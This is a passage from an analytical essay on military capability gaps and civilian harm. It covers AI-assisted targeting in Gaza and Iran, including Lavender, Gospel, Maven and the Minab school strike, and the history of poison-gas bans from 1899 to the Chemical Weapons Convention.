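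A gap therefore seems most likely to spare civilians when the stronger side has limited aims and the weaker side accepts defeat. Democracy does not guarantee that civilians will be spared. *Restraint or Propellant?*, a 2007 article by Downes on wars since 1900, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. Valentino and colleagues found that a state's political system had no effect. They suspect their result differs from Downes's partly because his 2006 study recorded only whether a state had targeted civilians, while they estimated the number of dead.

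Valentino and colleagues found that states that had ratified the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not intentionally kill fewer civilians than states that had not. This was true of democracies and of wars in which both sides had ratified the treaties. It also held when the world wars were left out, so it doesn't depend on a few enormous cases. The finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes that law will restrain a state with nothing to fear from its opponent. But comparing members with non-members cannot detect a treaty's influence if the treaty changes what all states regard as acceptable. The study also tested general rules about civilians, which a commander can interpret loosely, rather than a ban on a particular weapon.

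Neither study covers accidental deaths. Faster targeting could increase these even if no army ever attacked a civilian on purpose, and the increase could outweigh the benefit of a shorter war. Both samples also leave out civil wars, in which the gap between a government and its opponents can be widest. Chae, in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, argues that military capacity can either protect or endanger civilians in these wars. Weak armies endanger civilians because their soldiers are desperate and poorly controlled, and because they have little ability to pick out the right people. But if a government sees some purpose in harming civilians, a strong army makes it better at doing so. Decision-support software could help an army avoid harming civilians or help it harm them, depending on who gives the orders.

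### Cheap weapons and narrower gaps

AI may also close gaps, because many useful military systems need neither the largest models nor the best chips. Gupta and Reddie give the example of Zhousidun, a Chinese-made set of images for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A modest program trained on these images could help a cheap missile or drone hit the most important part of an expensive warship. A state that could never build a comparable navy might still inflict heavy losses on a navy that attacked it, and in the bargaining example, greater losses for the attacker leave more room for peace.

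That benefit comes before a war. Once fighting has started, cheap weapons may help the weaker side hold out, as they have in Ukraine, and both statistical studies found more deliberate killing of civilians in long wars of attrition.

Cheap weapons also spread to non-state groups. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn how to fly drones, though the attacks had begun to rise before those reports. So far, human skill rather than AI has spread from war zones. Software that steers a drone to its target would make much of that skill unnecessary.

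## AI-assisted targeting by the stronger side in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used decision-support systems to choose targets faster than their analysts could alone, against opponents with nothing comparable. Civilians died in both wars, including tens of thousands in Gaza. The number who died because of AI is harder to establish, since software does only part of the work that leads to a strike.

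### From data to a strike

AI-assisted targeting typically involves six steps, each with its own ways of going wrong.

| Step | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The system combines images, intercepted calls, radar signals, phone locations and old intelligence files | A file is out of date, or a phone has changed hands |
| Scoring | Software rates people or places by their resemblance to known targets | Civilians share traits with fighters |
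| Threshold | Officers decide how high a score makes someone a target | They set it low because they want more targets |
| Human review | An analyst or officer checks each candidate | The reviewer has too little time, or sees only the data that misled the software |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Staff or software predict how many bystanders would die, and a commander compares this with a limit | The prediction is wrong, or the limit is very high |
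| Strike | A unit attacks | The target has left, or the weapon misses |

Depending on the threshold, software that rarely makes mistakes can still produce a very inaccurate list. Suppose a territory has a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At one threshold, the software recognises 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Its list then contains 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so more than a quarter of the names are wrong. At a stricter threshold, it might recognise 60 percent of the fighters and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of everyone else. That list would contain 18,000 fighters and 970 civilians, so about 5 percent of the names would be wrong. The program is the same in both cases, and an officer rather than an engineer chooses the threshold.

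A human reviewer can catch the remaining mistakes, given enough time and some information that the software lacked. But people defer to machines even when the evidence plainly contradicts the machine. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By Crootof's account, the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with the icon for a fighter jet, and the crew trusted the icon even though a fighter is half the size of an airliner.

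Software does not score every target. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that American forces mostly use AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as bases come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. The dispute about Gaza is mostly over how software scored people, while the dispute about Iran is mostly over an old entry on one of those lists.

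### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups attacked Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. In the war that followed, Israel used two systems called Gospel and Lavender. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* includes both among the tools that have recommended targets to Israeli forces for years. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Officers who used Lavender say it scores people.

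In earlier campaigns in Gaza, the Israeli air force had tended to run out of targets, a problem that Gospel addressed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year and that the new system had produced 100 in a day. The military reported hitting about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or roughly 430 a day. In 2014 it had hit between 5,000 and 6,000 in 51 days, or at most 120 a day. Software doesn't explain all of the increase, since Israel also had much larger aims in 2023, but a campaign at that pace would have been difficult with 50 new targets a year.

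Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting. The Israeli military rejected their account.

| | What the officers alleged | What the Israeli military replied |
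|---|---|---|
| People marked | Up to 37,000 suspected militants in the first weeks | The system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
| Error rate | About 10 percent | It does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one |
| Review | About 20 seconds for each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
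| Permitted civilian deaths | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander | Officers assess each strike individually and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Being in a chat group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of phone or address. The 10 percent figure came from a check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army approved wide use of the list. If the rate held for all 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The real number might be higher, depending on who counts as a militant. One officer said the developers had trained the system partly on employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom this officer did not consider militants.

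At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. Such a check would catch a woman whom Lavender had misclassified as a man, but not a man it had flagged only because he had bought a militant's old phone.

Other errors could occur later. A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, where he was easier to hit and where his family would be too. Sometimes he had left by the time the bomb fell. The army estimated how many people were in the house by taking the number of usual residents and adjusting it for the share of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, the army counted five people in a house for ten, although it might have been empty or full of relatives from elsewhere.

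The anonymous officers could be mistaken or have a grievance, and nobody outside the Israeli military can check their numbers. But a lecture at Tel Aviv University in early 2023 gives their account some independent support. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, described software that starts from known members of a group and ranks other people by their resemblance to them. That description is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that Israel uses AI to predict who is a militant. The military's other replies mostly describe its required procedures, so they don't contradict officers who say the checks took seconds in practice.

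### Software and rules in the Gaza death toll

Even if every allegation about Lavender is true, misidentification may have caused fewer deaths than the rules on how many bystanders a strike could kill. If the software marked the targets of 100 strikes, 10 of them wrongly, and each strike also killed five bystanders, far below the alleged limit, the civilian dead would be 10 misidentified people and 500 bystanders. Error-free software would prevent the 10 wrong strikes and save 60 lives. Keeping the faulty software but limiting strikes to an average of one bystander death each would save 400.

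There is better evidence about those rules than about the software. Drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack but said that its forces had obeyed the law. An army could apply the same order to a target list that analysts had drawn up without the software.

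AI still mattered, because it supplied enough names for the army to use that permission thousands of times. The officers told Abraham that before the war, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior militants, and only after long work on each case. It then decided to include junior members, who were far too numerous to investigate individually. That decision created the demand for automation, and the army could not have carried it out on nearly the same scale otherwise.

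Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of November 2025, without separating fighters from civilians. In January 2025, when the total was about 47,000, the Israeli military said it had killed about 20,000 fighters, which would mean that more than half of the dead were civilians. The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025, when the ministry's total was about 53,000. If that list was complete, 83 percent of the dead were civilians. The military disputed the figures.

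It is not known how many of these people died because of Lavender or Gospel. The officers said reliance on Lavender was heaviest in the first weeks, but the war continued for about two years, with artillery and ground fighting as well as air strikes. Gaza is also among the most crowded places on earth, and Hamas built tunnels under its towns and fought from among its residents.

Gaza is a poor guide to wars between states, because Israel's opponent was an armed group. Hamas has no warships or air bases, so Israel looked for individuals, who are much harder to identify than radar stations. Israel also controls Gaza's population registry and much of its telephone network, and few states have comparable data on a rival's citizens. Hamas had little ability to deter Israel by threatening to retaliate on a similar scale.

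### Maven in the war on Iran

Iran is a better test of a capability gap between states because it has a navy, missiles and air defences. The United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The dead included Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the American forces relied on the Maven Smart System.

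Maven is a decision-support system from the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video programme that Google abandoned. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to attack a target and suggests a route and a munition. An officer can pick the target and the force that will strike it by clicking on a screen. After the attack, the system reviews the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

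Palantir and the Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024, and accounts differ on what it did there. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. Albergotti describes a more limited role, scanning and summarising documents. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* likewise reports that Claude does not directly create targets. Summaries can still affect targeting, because one that leaves out a crucial sentence can put a building on the list. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon did not end the use of language models in targeting. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* cites a government legal brief that revealed that Project Maven used Grok, a rival model, against Iran.

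According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven recognised objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for such software, so they are weak evidence of its performance in 2026. They also have little bearing on fixed sites whose coordinates an analyst entered years earlier.

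The gains in speed seem real, although the evidence comes from the commanders who used the systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, said that AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. AI has also sped up warnings to aircrew, a use that protects the military's own crews and doesn't involve choosing whom to kill. The Washington Institute's analysis, by an Air Force officer, quotes the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that these warnings now reached the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

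By 8 April, after 38 days, the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets hit, an average of about 340 a day. It called all of them legitimate. They included more than 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Cooper said American forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region.

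A faster force may harm fewer civilians if its war also ends sooner, as in the earlier example of two forces with different strike rates. In July, Cooper told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources of the news site Axios cited by O'Connor. But Iran did not surrender, and in late November it was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven could be used to find command posts and missile batteries, but not to determine whether destroying them would make Iran accept Trump's terms.

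### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), a UN fact-finding mission reached the same total, including 123 children. Fifteen of the children were six years old. The local prosecutor reported 156 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

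Trump at first blamed Iran and suggested it might have Tomahawk cruise missiles. But the United States is the only country in the war that fires Tomahawks, and within two weeks a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. In May, Cooper conceded only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

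The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had its own website (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

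Reports based on American officials offer three main explanations for the strike:

- **Outdated intelligence.** American databases still listed the whole compound as military. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database. This comes from a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises.
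- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software carried repeated alerts to verify old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
- **Over-reliance on AI.** Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had compressed hours of staff work on target lists into minutes, and that some CENTCOM staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab. It didn't.

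Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for errors that human reviewers missed. This doesn't show that Palantir was to blame, but it suggests that such a check was technically possible before the war. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them.

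Albergotti makes the fullest case that AI was not to blame. The base was a fixed target, the kind that analysts select in advance, military lawyers examine and reviewers check again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If these people had seen a school, they would have removed it from the list. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. On this view, more AI might have saved the children, since even an internet search would have found the school. The argument is convincing about the source of the error but less convincing about the review, because reviewers who expected the software to find problems had less reason to look for them.

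The reports also seem to conflict over the software. CNN's sources said people ignored alerts, while Bloomberg's said the system failed to raise one. Both could be right if the alerts warned only that the intelligence was old and staff expected Maven to notice that it was wrong. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That would fit Albergotti's account if Maven had taken the site from the existing list.

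Without AI, the false entry would still have been in the database, and a slower campaign might have hit the school a week later. American forces had made mistakes like this before. In 2015 they killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan, and Crootof cites research that attributes half of the incidents of civilian harm in that country to misidentification. AI probably changed the pace of the campaign. It made striking 1,000 targets in a day feasible, which left less time to question each one.

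American leaders chose that pace, and they had removed people who might have slowed it. From 2022 the Pentagon had hired about 166 staff to reduce civilian harm. Under Hegseth, it cut them to fewer than 20, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg. None of them reviewed the Minab site. The military believed the compound was an IRGC naval base. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the main target database, had given Iran's navy low priority for years, so the site was unlikely to be checked again. Each of these decisions would have been dangerous even without Maven.

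What part Claude played in the strike, if any, remains unknown. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not know either. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he also believed a human had made the final call. They are probably right, but human approval would have been a weak safeguard, because the person who approved the strike would have been relying on the same false entry.

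As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike. Its investigators submitted them to CENTCOM in April, and an official told CNN that they were delayed because failures going back years needed further study, according to Egypt Independent. Yet by early July, the military had not ordered the intelligence review that is standard after such a strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Because the findings are secret, explanations for the strike rest largely on leaks from officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame to another office or to a machine.

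Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of old data showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. Crootof, who strongly blames the Pentagon, thinks that nobody should face criminal liability for a wartime act unless someone acted wilfully. Crootof instead proposes compensating victims of accidents, partly to give militaries a reason to avoid such accidents.

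The New York Times documented war damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions, including the Minab school. Cooper denied that American munitions had hit any of the other 38 sites, according to a separate incident record from Airwars. His denial does not rule out Israeli munitions.

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. AI can therefore be used to check targeting as well as to speed it up.

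### How Iran struck back

Iran had no equivalent of Maven, but it didn't need one to find American bases, whose locations are public, or oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. O'Connor reports that in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the strait, which was effectively blockaded.

Much of the harm fell on countries that had not started the war. Iran attacked Gulf states even though they say they had not let American aircraft use their airspace for attacks on Iran. Iran argued that it was hitting American military and intelligence bases, which it treated as American territory. Gulf officials told New Lines Magazine that they were frustrated, and Saudi state media accused others of trying to drag the region into the war. A weaker state that cannot stop the bombers can still hurt its enemy's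 partners and trade, which gives those partners a reason to press for peace. However, Emirati and Qatari officials denied having lobbied Washington to stop.

Public support in the United States also kept falling as the war dragged on, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the conflict had probably contributed to the Republicans' election defeats on 3 November. A capability gap may make it easier for a government to start a war, but the American advantage did not keep voters on the government's side.

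## Poison gas from the 1899 ban to the Chemical Weapons Convention

Armies that had gassed each other in the First World War held back in the Second, usually explained by each side's ability to retaliate in kind. If that explanation is right, restraint on military AI would depend on rivals staying roughly equal, and neither Hamas nor Iran could answer AI-assisted targeting in kind. But armies may also have held back because they weren't ready to use gas, because it was not a very good weapon, or because of a taboo, a shared sense that using it is illegitimate regardless of how the enemy might respond.

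### The ban of 1899 and the attack at Ypres

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments banned gas shells before anyone had a working one. The parties to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". According to the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered much. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, saw no reason to think gas was crueller than sinking a ship at night.

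The 1899 declaration left large gaps. It banned only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas. It also applied only to wars between its parties, and it stopped applying to a war once a country outside it joined either side.

Early in the First World War, French troops used tear gas, and Germany fired shells that mixed an irritant with shrapnel, so that spreading gas was not their sole object. By the spring of 1915 the armies in the west had dug in, and Germany wanted a way to break through. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry some 150 tonnes of chlorine into the trenches opposite. The defenders suffocated or fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide, but Germany had too few reserves to exploit it.

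Germany released the gas from cylinders, not projectiles, so the attack arguably complied with the wording of the 1899 declaration while defeating its purpose. Germany also argued that gas was no more cruel than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

Retaliation led to escalation rather than restraint. Britain released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and the wind blew some of it back over British troops. Germany introduced phosgene, a deadlier gas, that December. In July 1917 it introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs and lingers for days. Armies on both sides fired gas in shells, which the declaration was meant to prevent. When the United States entered the war in 1917, the declaration ceased to apply by its own terms. The usual estimates for the whole war are about 1.3 million gas casualties and 90,000 deaths, though historians dispute both figures.

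Although the ban had failed, Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed on any later ban without it, because diplomats in the 1920s could present each new text as merely restating the old one. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, adds that the ban made gas controversial even when armies used it only against soldiers, whereas other weapons drew special outrage only for certain uses, such as attacks on civilians or shipwrecked sailors.

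### The Geneva Protocol

At a conference in Washington in 1922, a committee of military experts advised against a new ban on gas. It concluded that nobody could prohibit research into new gases or restrict the manufacture of gases that industry increasingly needed. The experts thought the only practical limit was to ban the use of gas against cities and civilians, as with high explosives. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how the American delegation overrode them and obtained a complete ban on use in the conference's treaty. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, but diplomats reused its wording on gas three years later.

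Fear of future gas attacks on cities helped build support for a ban. Price and Tannenwald trace much of this fear to the chemical industry and to officers in gas-warfare departments, who exaggerated the threat from future weapons to win tariffs and budgets. The campaign backfired by persuading people to ban gas rather than prepare for it. Veterans were less convinced, and the American Legion declared in 1926 that gas was among the most humane weapons of the war.

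The agreement that lasted came out of a 1925 conference on the arms trade in Geneva. The United States proposed a ban on exporting war gases. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them without gas while the industrial powers could still make their own. Delegates also could not easily tell a war gas from an industrial chemical. They decided that a ban on trade would be of little value without a ban on use, and signed a separate protocol, barely a page long, that prohibited the use in war of poison gas and, at Poland's proposal, bacteriological weapons.

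The Geneva Protocol did not ban making or storing gas, and it provided for no inspections. Its parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders explains that this made it a contract, which did not protect colonies, rebels or states that had not joined, and which a victim could treat as void once an enemy broke it. Many governments made this explicit in reservations, stating that they would no longer consider themselves bound towards a state if its forces, or those of its allies, violated the Protocol. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a guide from an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, therefore calls it a no-first-use agreement.

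A promise not to strike first has practical advantages over a promise to disarm. In the earlier example of two states under inspection, a state no longer gains by cheating once the chance of detection reaches one half. A large gas attack on an army is almost certain to be detected even without inspectors, because the victims would notice it. Stockpiles also shorten the cheat's head start. Britain needed five months to retaliate with gas after Ypres, but a country with a stockpile could retaliate within days. But both sides have to keep the weapon, and neither can be sure that the other's stockpile is only for retaliation.

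### Ethiopia, China and the war in Europe

The Geneva Protocol soon failed to prevent gas attacks on countries that could not retaliate in kind. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Protocol when Italian aircraft attacked Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936. Italy argued that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Japan used gas in China between 1937 and 1945. It had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so the Protocol did not bind it during the war.

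Many people expected the same in Europe, and Britain gave its civilians gas masks. Germany murdered people with gas in its death camps, but neither Germany nor Britain used gas against the other's troops or cities, even though both bombed civilians.

| War | Could the victims answer in kind? | Did anyone use lethal gas as a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | Not at first, but within months | Yes, both sides |
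| Italy in Ethiopia | No | Yes |
| Japan in China | Hardly | Yes |
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan in the Pacific | To a limited extent | No |
| United States in Korea and Vietnam | No, though their Soviet ally could have | No |

### Fear of retaliation

The threat of retaliation in kind best explains the contrast between Ethiopia and Europe. European governments warned each other that they would answer gas with gas, and German commanders took the threat seriously. The general in charge of Germany's chemical troops later recalled the decision not to use gas against the Normandy landings. He wrote that starting gas warfare while the Allies controlled the air might have had "incalculable consequences for our homeland".

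But the explanation doesn't fit the First World War, in which both sides had gas and kept using it. It also doesn't explain why, in what Price calls "scores of wars", states with chemical weapons did not use them against opponents that could not retaliate in kind. Price and Tannenwald's examples include the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

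The list is impressive, though some of the cases are weaker than they look. Other historians think Soviet forces probably did use gas in Afghanistan. The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, but not lethal gas. An enemy without gas may also have had an ally with large stocks of it, which is why so many reservations to the Protocol mention allies.

The Pacific war is the best evidence for Price's argument. American troops were dying in large numbers to clear Japanese soldiers out of caves, and the American general Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". Japan had used gas in China but had little prospect of using it on American cities. The United States still did not use it, partly because President Roosevelt disliked gas, a dislike his successor, Harry Truman, did not seem to share. Price wonders whether the United States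 would have used gas if the island campaign had lasted another year or two, so the taboo was probably not yet very firm.

### Armies that had not prepared for gas

Germany was also less ready for gas warfare than its enemies feared. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that many of its newest agents were not yet in a form that troops could deliver when war began. Quick victories with tanks and aircraft then made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials ran short. In an earlier book, *Cooperation Under Fire*, Legro attributed much of the restraint to military culture. Officers plan, buy and train for the kind of war they favour, and leave other weapons unused even when they might help. Neither the German nor the British army favoured gas.

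Price and Tannenwald accept that armies were unprepared but think this needs explaining too. They argue that armies never made gas a standard weapon in large part because of legal and moral opposition to it. A ban may therefore have most of its effect years before a war. If officers expect that politicians won't let them use a weapon, they have little reason to spend money or training time on it, and it isn't ready when war comes.

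### Whether gas was worth using

The historian Bret Devereaux dismisses most of this argument. In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), he argues that the strongest armies gave up gas because it doesn't work well for them.

Protecting soldiers against gas is cheap. By Devereaux's figures, a modern mask and suit cost roughly $500 to $600 per soldier, less than a rifle, so an army of 100,000 could equip itself for about $60 million. The same equipment would not protect soldiers against a one-ton bomb. Killing many people in the open also requires enormous quantities of gas. In 1995 a Japanese cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin in crowded Tokyo subway trains, close to ideal conditions for an attacker, and killed 12 people. Lingering gases such as mustard also hinder a modern army's need to move fast, because they block ground that its own troops need to cross.

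Devereaux argues that gas remains useful when two weak armies face each other in fixed positions, or when one wants to terrorise civilians who have no masks. A strong army could use it against a weak one but has no need to, because it wins anyway. This is his answer to the scores of wars that Price cites. He also points out that the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, weapons they expect to need, while the United States and Russia were willing to destroy their chemical weapons. He concludes that states ban weapons only "after they are basically useless anyway", and that a gas able to defeat masks would bring chemical warfare back.

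The argument explains much, including why Hitler and Stalin, who had few scruples, left their gas in storage. But professional soldiers disagreed about the value of gas for decades, and Waitt's view of the Japanese caves conflicts with the claim that strong armies never need it. Price adds that most new weapons work poorly at first and improve as armies use them. The ban interrupted that process for gas, so its low value today may partly result from restraint.

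Statistical studies have not settled whether deterrence or norms better explain why states with chemical weapons didn't use them. In the *Nonproliferation Review* in 2019, Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar tested both explanations on wars between states in the twentieth century and found that norms were the better one. In a reply, *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, Allison and Herzog (2019) showed that the study had misdescribed its data. It reported 222 cases of chemical weapons use between 1900 and 2000, but these were pairings of states at war, the data stopped in 1990, and only 29 pairings met the study's own threshold for a confirmed violation. Six of those involved other weapons, such as expanding bullets. The remaining 23 came from four wars, with 18 from the First World War and two from after 1945.

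There have been so few wars that one conflict dominates any trend, and no statistical method can separate a growing taboo from other changes since 1918. Allison and Herzog think the study neglected military usefulness and that the reasons for restraint probably differ from case to case. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* describes taboos, lack of benefit, norms and deterrence as often reinforcing one another. That seems right for Europe in the 1940s, where all of them favored restraint. Cases in which they conflict are more informative, and most of them came later.

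### Iraq's use of gas against Iran and at Halabja

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was soon stuck in a war of trenches and mass infantry attacks. Both states had joined the Geneva Protocol, but from 1983 Iraq used mustard gas and later nerve agents, causing tens of thousands of Iranian casualties. Iran, whose troops sometimes lacked even rifles, could not retaliate with chemical weapons until 1987, and then only on a small scale. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq, killing an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 people, most of them civilians.

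These attacks fit both the retaliation account and Devereaux's, since the front was static and the victims had little protection and could not retaliate in kind. They fit a taboo less well, but Price and Tannenwald find signs of one in Iraq's behaviour. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, and even then it claimed to support the general prohibition and pleaded self-defence, whereas Germany in 1915 had argued openly that gas was no worse than shells. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they saw it differently because "you are living on a civilized continent".

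A rule has some force if violators feel obliged to lie about breaking it. But the ban didn't save anyone in Halabja, and other governments did little to enforce it. Price notes that the Reagan administration, which favoured Iraq in the war, largely played the attacks down. The Protocol also applied poorly to Halabja because it covers wars between states, not what a government does to its own people.

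### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, closed most of the Protocol's gaps. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep chemical weapons. This promise binds each member whatever the others do, so none has the right to retaliate with them. A member attacked with gas has to rely on protection, other weapons and help from abroad.

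The Convention also addresses the problem that the experts of 1922 could not solve. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon, not just those on a fixed list, unless a state holds the chemical for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that match that purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, lets a state keep chlorine for treating water but not for filling bombs.

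Each new member must declare its weapons and the factories that made them within 30 days. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, check the declared stocks against what they find and then monitor the destruction of the weapons. Civilian industry also reports to the OPCW, under rules that depend on how useful a chemical is in peacetime.

| List | Examples | Peaceful uses | Main controls |
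|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | No state may hold more than one tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Limited, such as inks and dyes | Yearly declarations and inspections above fairly small amounts |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, chloropicrin | Large-scale industry and farming | Declarations and inspections above larger amounts |

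Inspectors can check a factory partly by comparing how much of a chemical it bought with how much it used and still holds. If an ink maker bought 100 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year, but its ink contains 65 tonnes and its tanks hold 5, the company has to explain where the other 30 tonnes went. This method can miss small thefts, but it can reveal the loss of the many tonnes an army would need.

A party can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any place in another member state. The host may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, which reduces the risk that inspectors will learn enough to plan an attack. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A search that found nothing would embarrass the government that demanded it and might lead the other state to demand one in return.

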